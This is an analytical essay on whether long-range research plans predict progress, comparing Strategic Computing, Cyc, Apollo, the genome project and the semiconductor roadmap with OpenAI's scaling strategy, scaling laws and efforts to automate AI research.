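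Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, drew it as a pyramid. The base was infrastructure, such as research computers and a service for making experimental chips. The next layer was microelectronics, followed by new computer designs and then AI software for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning. The layer above that was three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an assistant for air force pilots and a battle-planning system for the navy. Machine intelligence was at the top.

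Kahn wanted to pursue the research first and see which applications it made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the programme to Congress and wanted applications with target dates to drive the research. The October 1983 plan included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's ten-year timelines. It didn't explain how results would get from one level of the pyramid to the next, or how engineers could design a vehicle around technology that didn't exist yet.

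The planners wanted the vehicle to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres per hour, scout a target and report back. They calculated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while existing machines managed 30 to 40 million. The computer would have to be between 250 and about 3,300 times faster, and occupy at most 15 cubic feet. The software would also have to apply rules at least 70 times faster than existing expert systems. So the vehicle depended on better chips, computers and vision software all arriving within the same few years.

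Martin Marietta, the company that built the vehicle, first demonstrated it publicly in May 1985. The vision system might find the edge of the road one day and miss it the next. Shadows, asphalt patches and the low autumn sun glinting on pebbles all confused it. One road-following program assumed that the ground was flat, and another could handle hills but not bends. A program that handled both was too slow for the vehicle's computers.

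DARPA needed to keep Congress interested, so it added an extra demonstration each year. Before one demonstration, the engineers ran over 400 tests in two months. They chose cautious methods that would meet the next milestone. This left little time to try the riskier software university researchers were developing, although testing that software was one of the vehicle's main purposes.

In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres per hour on the road, four more than the milestone required, and steered around plastic bins. The next day a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the programme. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University complained that it was "too much demo-driven" and that the company spent much of its effort combining existing techniques for show. DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. Speed on a test road had become a misleading measure,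 because the engineers could increase it with methods that would not take the vehicle across open country. The programme had still made some real progress. In the summer of 1987 a team from the company Hughes had used the same vehicle for the first cross-country drive in which a machine chose its own route.

Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile built a van with DARPA money and no public deadlines. It began at ten centimetres per second, and the researchers deliberately tested it in difficult light and on rough ground. A successor reached 62 miles per hour on the highway using neural networks, a method that Strategic Computing had discounted. The van outlived the programme, which suggests that the demonstration schedule was partly responsible for the programme's problems. But in 1991 the team still had no vision system that worked on every kind of road, so relaxing the schedule would not have solved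 the main problem.

Results elsewhere were mixed in ways the planners hadn't expected. Expert systems and vision, which had looked most promising, disappointed most. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded the goals of 1983. The navy got two useful planning systems, while DARPA cancelled the pilot's assistant after it yielded some components. By some accounts, a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. The chip-making service, which let university researchers send in designs and get back working chips, also lasted.

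The US National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) notes that the best speech recognition products came from statistical methods developed largely outside mainstream AI. It concludes that nobody could have predicted this, and that funders should support competing approaches. It also describes a hardware mistake much like Japan's. Several companies sold expensive computers built to run LISP, the main AI programming language of the time. The market for them depended heavily on Strategic Computing and collapsed when ordinary workstations caught up.

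Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme. Kahn, Cooper and most of the other founders had left by the end of 1985, and budget cuts followed. Later managers moved the money to high-performance computing, where progress was faster, and DARPA let the original goal lapse without a public review. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what the programme might have achieved if it had supported networking instead of AI, since Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no money. Kahn regarded networking as central at the time, but one of the programme's managers kept it out.

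Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed because its parts never connected, and that "no rational plan can hope to connect them in advance" when researchers still have to invent the parts. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, suggests instead that many of the goals were premature. The history of the vehicle fits both explanations. Better management could have put more research software on it, but would not have supplied the missing vision methods.

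### Cyc and the Human Brain Project

The Fifth Generation also prompted American computer companies to set up a research consortium in Texas, where Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. Lenat planned to have staff write down common sense by hand as logical statements, for example that people stay dead once they have died, until the system could learn the rest by reading. He expected this to take roughly a decade. Cyc became a private company in 1994, and its staff were still entering knowledge when Lenat died in 2023, after about 2,000 person-years of work and tens of millions of statements. Cyc never became able to learn mostly by itself. Language models meanwhile learned much everyday knowledge from text, broadly in line with Sutton's bitter lesson.

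Cyc's target survived for so long because no result counted clearly against it. If the system failed, its builders could blame missing knowledge and add more statements. A milestone such as "learns a new subject from a textbook by 1995, or we change the method" would have forced a decision. The company also kept most of Cyc private, so outsiders could rarely test it. The company did find paying customers, and it released part of Cyc's knowledge as OpenCyc, which CRA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* lists among the resources that AI researchers have shared.

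The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that scientists could build a working model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union made his Human Brain Project one of its two "flagship" research programmes, which was expected to last ten years and cost about €1 billion. The plan was to combine scattered data about the brain in one vast computer simulation. This approach depended on being able to start before neuroscientists agreed on which details of the brain a simulation had to include.

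Many of them thought it premature. In July 2014, after the project's leaders had dropped most research on thinking and behaviour from its core, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening a boycott. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015 and criticised the project's governance, under which some of the people who allocated the money also received it. New leaders replaced Markram's small executive board and turned the project towards shared tools. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without a simulated human brain. It left detailed brain atlases, experimental computers that imitate nerve cells, and EBRAINS, an online platform for brain data and software. Over the same ten years, AI had made great progress using artificial neurons far simpler than the ones Markram wanted to simulate.

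### Apollo and the human genome

In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade, and NASA did so in July 1969. The National Research Council contrasts Apollo with Strategic Computing on the grounds that Apollo was mainly engineering and drew on established science. According to Roland and Shiman, Apollo's spacecraft had over seven million parts that had to work together. A plan can therefore succeed even if it depends on a huge number of things going right. NASA's engineers knew what each part had to do, and could test it and replace it if it failed. Strategic Computing's planners could specify what the vehicle's vision system had to do, but nobody knew how to build one that did it.

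NASA also left much of the plan open. When Kennedy set the goal, NASA hadn't decided how to reach the Moon's surface. More than a year later, it chose to send a small lander down from lunar orbit instead of landing the whole spacecraft. It also redesigned the crew's capsule after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. It finished in 2003, two years early and slightly under budget. Biologists had been able to read DNA since the 1970s, but in 1990 the method was far too slow and expensive for a whole genome. The plan therefore needed research only to make a known method faster and cheaper. Progress was easy to measure by counting the letters read with no more than one error in 10,000. Laboratories in six countries could divide the chromosomes among them, and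 a delay at one didn't ruin the work of the others. The leaders wrote new five-year plans in 1993 and 1998, and a rival private effort that began in 1998 gave them another reason to hurry.

However, the project's definition of "finished" allowed gaps. The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read. Other researchers completed it in 2022. The project's leaders had sensibly chosen a target they could reach, rather than the literal whole genome.

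### How the semiconductor roadmap worked

Since the 1960s, chip makers had roughly doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so. Each new generation required better printing equipment, purer materials and new testing machines, all from different suppliers and all ready at the same time. No company could order the others to be ready. In 1992 the American industry began to publish a shared roadmap instead, and by the end of the decade companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined. It worked like this:

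1. Experts from companies, universities and government laboratories agreed on how small transistors should become in each generation, up to 15 years ahead.
2. Working groups calculated what this required of each technology, such as how precisely a machine would have to print a pattern.
3. They put the requirements in tables and coloured each entry. White meant that manufacturers had a solution, yellow that they knew of one but had to develop it, and red that nobody knew how to do it.
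4. Suppliers competed to solve the yellow and red entries by whatever method they liked.
5. The groups updated the tables every year and wrote a full new edition every second year.

The roadmap fixed targets and dates but not methods, and it had no central budget. A red entry publicly marked a target that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see where a discovery would be worth a lot of money. The Fifth Generation planners, by contrast, filled a similar gap by choosing a method. Competition also protected the industry from bad predictions. Companies expected to print chips with extreme ultraviolet light in the 2000s, but the technique didn't reach mass production until nearly 2020. In the meantime, manufacturers found ways to print finer patterns with their older machines.

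The last edition came out in 2016, and IEEE took over the work with a broader successor. By then, smaller transistors no longer ran much faster, because higher speeds would have overheated the chips. Only a handful of companies could still afford the most advanced factories, and they had less reason to share plans with one another. Customers also wanted different things from chips in phones, data centres and sensors, so transistor size no longer suited everyone as a target. The roadmap had coordinated hundreds of companies for over twenty years, but only while they shared the goal of making transistors smaller.

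### Four conditions

These programmes differ in four ways that might explain their results: whether the science was settled, whether planners could measure the target, whether the parts could succeed separately, and how often the plan changed.

| Programme | Settled science | Measurable target | Separable parts | Frequent revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | No | Yes for speed, no for usefulness | Partly | Language changed, central bet kept |
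| Strategic Computing | No | Yes for the applications | No | Yes, but chaotic |
| Cyc | No | No | Partly | Rarely on the main method |
| Human Brain Project | No | No | Partly | Only after a revolt |
| Apollo | Mostly | Yes | Yes for design and testing | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Semiconductor roadmap | Mostly, for the next few years | Yes | Yes | Yes, every year |

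Strategic Computing had numerical targets and changed its plans constantly, so those two conditions aren't enough. Its targets arguably made things worse, because they committed engineers to results that no known method could achieve. The clearest difference between the two groups is settled science, which also helps with the other conditions because planners who understand how something works can decide what to measure, divide the job sensibly, and tell a delay from a dead end.

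Seven cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the three successes meet all four. These programmes are also here because they are famous, and people remember triumphs and expensive disappointments better than ordinary projects. Other programmes fit the pattern less well. Physicists understood how to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb from much newer science than Apollo's, though by trying several methods in parallel. Anyone who fills in such a table also already knows how each programme ended, and may be tempted to call the science settled wherever the plan worked.

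The programmes also faced different standards. Critics judge Strategic Computing by its promise of machine intelligence, but Roland and Shiman think that, purely as research funding, it probably spent its money as well as any other government programme.

### A state-led AGI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. Congress would fund long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Defense Department would give AI supplies high priority. The commission defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The recommendation specifies the goal, the rival and the likely recipients of the money, but not the research steps, their order, a test of success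 or a date. It is closer to Kennedy's speech than to NASA's plans, although the public could easily check whether Kennedy's goal had been met.

Judged by the four conditions, such a project would fall between Apollo and the Fifth Generation. Engineers can plan power stations, chips and data centres much as NASA planned rockets. The building projects are also separable, since a late power station in one state needn't stop work in another. The research meets the conditions less well, because people still disagree about what counts as AGI and nobody can yet say which discoveries it requires. A government could handle this by setting a plan for the construction and leaving the research methods open. But large contracts with today's leading companies would favour the methods those companies already use, even if no official chose them.

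The hardware risk is smaller than it was in the 1980s. ICOT's machines suited one family of programming languages, whereas today's AI chips can run many kinds of neural network and have a large commercial market. The risk would rise again if a government designed its chips and buildings around one way of training models and researchers then found a better one.

Advocates of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, want several countries to share computers and researchers in one public institution. Most versions specify the institution but leave its research programme open. That avoids committing early to one method, but it may not prevent disputes over who controls the money, which caused trouble for the Human Brain Project, another large European collaboration. CERN's physicists can also usually agree on which machine to build next, an advantage that an AI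 laboratory would lack.

Actual US programmes have been less ambitious about AGI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, lists more than 90 measures, such as faster permits for data centres and support for exports. A government can carry out most of them by itself, and none is a step in building AGI.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closer to a research programme. It directs the Department of Energy to link its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges for the platform and requires a yearly review of the list. In February 2026 the department announced 26 challenges, including fusion energy. The order therefore fixes the shared equipment and administrative deadlines but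 allows the scientific goals to change.

This resembles the parts of earlier programmes that lasted, such as Strategic Computing's chip-making service and the Human Brain Project's data platform. CRA, the American association of computing researchers, recommended something similar in its roadmap: open data, software and test facilities that people with different approaches could all use. CRA argued that these would save each project from building everything again.

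The Genesis Mission's broadest aim, to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, has no agreed measure. Under the order, the department also had to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge within 270 days. A demonstration can expose problems early, but it gives staff, like Martin Marietta's engineers before them, an incentive to pick a task they already know how to do.

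## Scaling one method as the plan

The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing had detailed plans and fell short of them. OpenAI started in December 2015 with a very short plan, and ten years later it was making some of the most capable AI systems in the world. According to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, which introduces an interview with the company's president, a meeting in Napa before OpenAI opened produced a three-step technical plan that the company has followed for a decade. Summify's *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing*, a machine-written summary of the interview, lists the steps:

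1. Solve reinforcement learning.
2. Solve unsupervised learning.
3. Gradually learn more complicated things.

In unsupervised learning, a system finds patterns in data without the correct labels that people provide in supervised learning, such as the word "cat" for each picture of a cat.

Today's leading systems fit this description well. Developers train a network on huge amounts of unlabelled text, improve it with reinforcement learning, and move on to harder tasks. If Brockman is right, a three-line plan did more for AI than Japan's and DARPA's ten-year schedules. But according to The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026), he gave the interview in April 2026, when the successful methods were already known. The goals OpenAI published in June 2016 are better evidence of what its founders expected.

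### The goals of June 2016

OpenAI (2016) set four technical goals, signed by Sutskever, Brockman, Musk and Sam Altman, now the company's chief executive.

| Goal in 2016 | What OpenAI did | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure progress with one score across many simulated environments | Released Universe, a large collection of games and websites for training agents, then abandoned it | Not the company's measure of progress |
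| Get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework | Trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, closed the robotics team by 2021, later returned to robotics | Not met |
| Build an agent that carries out complex tasks described in words and asks when they are unclear | Built the GPT models and ChatGPT | Met |
| Train one agent to solve every game in the first version of the score | Beat the world champions at one game, Dota 2 | Not met in that form |

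OpenAI met only one of the four goals, the one on language, but it mattered far more than the founders could have known. In 2016 they wrote that no promising algorithms existed for holding a conversation or following complex instructions, and that they expected to develop new ones.

OpenAI's Universe project was a good idea, but the company tried it before training language models. daily.dev, summarising an interview with the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, lists it among the company's failed projects. Universe let an agent see a screen and use a keyboard and mouse, as a person does. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that the founders had this idea in November 2015, because an AI that could use any program could help with almost any task. He thinks AI crossed the threshold for using computers with GPT-6 Astra in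 2026. OpenAI got there by training language models first, whereas Universe's agents had to learn from the screen with almost no idea what the words on it meant.

In the 2016 document, the founders chose steps by closeness to a goal, picking projects for their potential to raise the score. A program that predicts text would have scored almost nothing at first, because it couldn't act in any environment. The founders' decision to reserve a significant share of the company's research for new ideas, especially ones that didn't fit its current worldview, was more useful than their list of goals. They made this decision because "our current ideas will not be enough".

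### From product reviews to reasoning models

In April 2017 the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford, with Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever, reported that a network trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews had unexpectedly learned to detect whether a review was favourable. One of its 4,096 units, or artificial neurons, tracked this even though the training data did not include such labels, probably because knowing whether a reviewer liked the product makes the next words easier to predict. With a little labelled data added afterwards, the network scored 91.8% on a standard test of judging film reviews, against a previous best of 90.2%. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, Brockman used the result to illustrate how he expected larger models on faster hardware to behave in qualitatively new ways.

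OpenAI noticed the power of scaling in a different project, an agent that played Dota. Brockman told the podcast Cheeky Pint that the company never set out to prove that scaling worked. The team began with 16 processor cores and kept doubling them, and each time the agent seemed to get twice as good. Brockman had first tried to manage the project by setting dates for beating particular players. The team missed the first date, so he instead set dates for running experiments and adding features, because people could control those.

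The agent's progress was hard to interpret, even for people watching it closely. Just before its matches against two of the world's best players in August 2017, a new version seemed broken because it took damage it could easily have avoided. But when a semi-professional player moved in to finish it off, he lost, because the agent had learned to bait opponents. In April 2019, a team of five such agents beat the world champions in a version of the game with a restricted choice of characters. The agents had trained for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game.

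The first GPT model, in June 2018, combined Radford's approach with the transformer, which Google researchers had published a year earlier. It had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and learned by predicting the next word in thousands of books. With some extra training for each task, it beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 language tests. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and could attempt tasks such as summarising without extra training. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion and could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. In two years OpenAI had made the model about 1,500 times larger with broadly the same method, which is the best example of scaling as a plan.

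GPT-3 was impressive but unreliable, and the remedy came from research on safety. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody could easily write a formula for a good backflip, so people watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, about 900 times. OpenAI later adapted this to language models:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
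2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learns to predict their rankings.
3. The model writes new answers, the second network scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT used the same technique. Brockman told Stratechery that ChatGPT's success surprised him, since OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test it.

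Reasoning models combined the two lines of work again. Researchers at Google showed in 2022 that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to make o1, released in September 2024, better at producing long chains of reasoning. o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that answered directly, solved 12%.

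This worked partly because a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem. 张's Chinese-language article *我们距离RSI还有多远？* cites Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, who explains that a model imitating written reasoning has to match every word, including the unimportant ones. Reinforcement learning uses only whether the answer was right, so the useful signal doesn't get lost. Millidge adds that an intermediate stage of training on artificial reasoning examples takes a model about 80% of the way. Reinforcement learning succeeded once it had a good starting point, which was also the difference between Universe and Astra.

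### How much the three steps predicted

A plan makes a prediction only if it rules out some approaches. Someone who followed OpenAI's three steps in 2015 would not have written down common sense by hand, as Cyc's staff did, or simulated a brain in biological detail. They also would not have relied mainly on labelled data. This choice was risky because labelled data was behind most of the recent successes in recognising images and speech, but it turned out well.

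The plan's three steps ruled out few other approaches, and the third excluded almost nothing. Training robots, playing games in simulated worlds, predicting video and predicting text all fit the steps equally well, and OpenAI tried all four. The plan doesn't mention text, transformers, human feedback or even scaling. Google DeepMind was also working on reinforcement and unsupervised learning at the time, so the plan would have looked just as prophetic if AI had advanced through DeepMind's game-playing agents. Sutskever's 2017 email suggests he expected something closer to that.

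The order of the steps was also misleading. Reinforcement learning comes first on the list, but in the systems that worked, developers applied it to models already trained on unlabelled text. In 2016 LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. That describes ChatGPT's training better than OpenAI's own plan does. Yet LeCun later called language models a dead end, so someone can be roughly right about which methods matter and how much, and still fail to recognise the approach that combines them.

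张 reports that Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, sees Radford's move from games to predicting text as a flash of human intuition rather than optimisation. OpenAI deserves credit for hiring Radford and giving the idea a lot of computing power once it worked, but these are the strengths of a good research organisation with a loose agenda. OpenAI's history supports backing general learning methods that improve with more computing power, much as Sutton recommends in "The Bitter Lesson", but it is weak evidence that anyone knew the route in advance.

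Since then OpenAI has concentrated its effort much more. Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company shut down its video generator, Sora, to put its limited computing power into the GPT models. Brockman said the question of how far text models can go was settled: "it is going to go to AGI". Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting on them, he answered "absolutely, yes", but said a company has to choose. He compared researchers to vectors, or arrows, which add up if they are aligned and cancel out if they point in random directions.

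The comparison exaggerates how much effort variety wastes. A hundred people who pull equally hard in random directions typically produce a net pull of about ten, not zero. Research results also don't add up like forces, because if one person finds a good direction, the others can follow. Brockman's better argument is that computing power is scarce. He also told Kantrowitz that almost any mathematically sound idea gives fairly good results with deep learning. If so, there are probably several routes to AGI, and OpenAI is concentrating on one because it doesn't have enough computing power to pursue the others.

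### What scaling laws predict

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a model's prediction error fell smoothly and predictably as they increased its size, its data and its computation. This made scaling attractive as a plan because a company could estimate the benefit of a much larger model before paying for it. The formula that researchers now usually quote comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022:

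L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln p.
- E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.
- A/N^a is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size. N is the number of parameters.
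- B/D^b is the extra error that comes from limited data. D is the number of tokens in the training text.

Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to the results. In a 2024 re-analysis of DeepMind's data, Epoch AI estimated that E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The table applies these values to a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, and to three larger projects. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D.

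| Change | Parameters | Tokens | Relative computation | Error from size | Error from data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| Model 10 times larger | 10 billion | 20 billion | 10 | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.33 |
| Model and data each 3.2 times larger | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 10 | 0.239 | 0.233 | 2.29 |
| Model and data each 10 times larger | 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |

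Making the model ten times larger removes 55% of the error that comes from its limited size but lowers the total loss by only 8%, from 2.53 to 2.33. On average, the model goes from being as uncertain as someone choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens to someone choosing among 10.3. With the data fixed at 20 billion tokens, even an infinitely large model couldn't reach a loss below 2.17. Dividing the same tenfold increase in computation evenly between model and data lowers the loss more than using it all to enlarge the model.

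The 2020 paper, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", put too much weight on model size and too little on data. It recommended that a developer with ten times more computation make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which took about the same computation to train but had four times as many parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Later studies traced the 2020 mistake largely to how the paper had counted the parameters and computation of small models and tuned their training.

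Epoch AI later found that one of the 2022 paper's published formulas didn't fit the paper's own data and that its margins of error were far too narrow, although the corrected figures still supported growing model size and training data equally. Developers have since departed from equal growth because it minimises the cost of training a model, while a company that serves millions of users cares more about the cost of running it, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla.

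For about two years, companies that followed the best available scaling law built models that were too large for their data. They could correct the mistake in the next model. The same mistake would have been much more expensive under a plan that fixed model sizes ten years ahead.

### Why the formula can't predict abilities

Loss is an average over all tokens, so it doesn't show which tokens a model has become better at predicting. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit that completes a sum. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3, on those tokens, while a model that can add has a loss of almost zero. Learning to add therefore lowers the overall loss by only 0.00023. The tenfold larger model in the table lowered it by 0.197, over 800 times as much, so we can't tell from that drop whether the model learned to add.

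In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many abilities that were nearly absent in smaller models and appeared rather suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. For example, a five-digit answer counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success rate on whole answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. Someone who needs correct sums will therefore see little benefit for a long time and then a lot at once, even though accuracy on each digit improves steadily.

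OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It could also predict the model's success on some programming problems. But OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that other abilities remained hard to predict. On one test, for example, models had got worse as they grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

More recent figures connect loss to ability, but only in retrospect. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most modern methods harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a great deal of data. He published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code, which is easier to predict than ordinary text. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce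 groundbreaking mathematics, according to the overfeed.news summary *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He may well be right, but nobody could have predicted groundbreaking mathematics from a loss of 0.76 before it happened, and we can't tell from the curve which abilities would appear at 0.70.

### How much of the progress came from scale

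Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper, is now chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's own figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but points out that it measures a model before reinforcement learning and so misses everything that comes afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models on an index of capability:

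| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but is less capable than the reasoning models o1 and o3. A company that had ranked its projects by prediction loss alone would have chosen GPT-4.5. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that with loss held constant, the capability of open-weight reasoning models still rose about half as fast as the frontier for such models. He isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' private models.

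Training on text still matters. In late 2024 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, predicted that pretraining (the first stage of training, on text) as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. But Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as confirmation that pretraining has not reached its limit.

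Scale alone does not easily explain the acceleration, because under the scaling formula each tenfold increase brings a smaller gain than the last. OpenAI did scale up, and Brockman told Stratechery that Astra's training run was its first on more than 100,000 AI chips. But Pachocki also thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, so he evidently sees room for better methods as well as larger training runs.

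Kaplan writes more explicitly that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, yet the models are enormously more capable. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests and estimated that better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of computation by about six each year, twice the rate that Genewein and colleagues assume. At six times a year, three years of better algorithms have the same effect as a 216-fold increase in computation.

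Scale and ideas are partly inseparable, though these estimates make them look separate. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need a lot of it to find out which ideas work. The benefit of an idea can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the improvements that researchers had made between 2012 and 2023. An earlier estimate had put their combined effect at a factor of 22,000, but the paper's small experiments could account for less than a factor of 100. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the most important improvement. Its advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computation, so a small test in 2017 would have shown only a modest gain.

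Brockman now describes progress in similar terms. He told Stratechery that it looks like a smooth exponential from a distance, but close up it consists of "paradigm shifts". Two years earlier, he said, people at OpenAI would have thought a useful assistant needed to take in extremely long texts at once. Instead, models with shorter limits got surprisingly far by writing notes to themselves. O'Neill makes the same point with Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily, but that growth depended on many separate inventions.

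### What the sceptics got right

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, about the future of the field. Seventy-six percent of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Critics of the large AI companies often cited this as evidence that the companies were heading for a dead end.

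Anyone who inferred from the survey that progress would soon slow down was wrong, since AI went from struggling with olympiad problems to proving famous theorems within two years. But the question was about *current* approaches, and companies did more than scale those up. They added far more reinforcement learning, let models work for hours with tools and notes, and found better ways to pretrain them. The survey didn't define what counted as a current approach. The sceptics look mistaken if the term covers reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, which was still recent in early 2025, when o1 had been available for only a few months. If that counts as a new approach, they could claim that events support them.

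In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research with much bigger computers. He doubted that making everything 100 times larger would by itself transform AI. Evidence from 2026 supports his view that new methods are important. It gives less support to the idea that a period of pure scaling had ended, because methods improved throughout that period and companies kept scaling afterwards.

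Sutton remains a different kind of sceptic. Some companies use his bitter lesson to justify scaling language models, but he doesn't think it supports this. He objects that these models learn from what people have written, which is a kind of built-in human knowledge. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. That estimate is hard to test.

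### Building an AI to do the research

If progress depends on discoveries that nobody can list in advance, a company could try to automate the work of discovery. The main step in this newest form of the single plan is to build an AI that can do AI research, which then finds the remaining steps. Popper's objection doesn't apply to this plan, because people can plan to build such an AI without describing what it will discover.

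In autumn 2025 OpenAI set out to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had met the first target. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or stop.

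A second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. Comparing March with October is complicated because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They may avoid hopeless ones, which raises the success rate, but they probably also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, so the agents could have improved more since March than the figures show.

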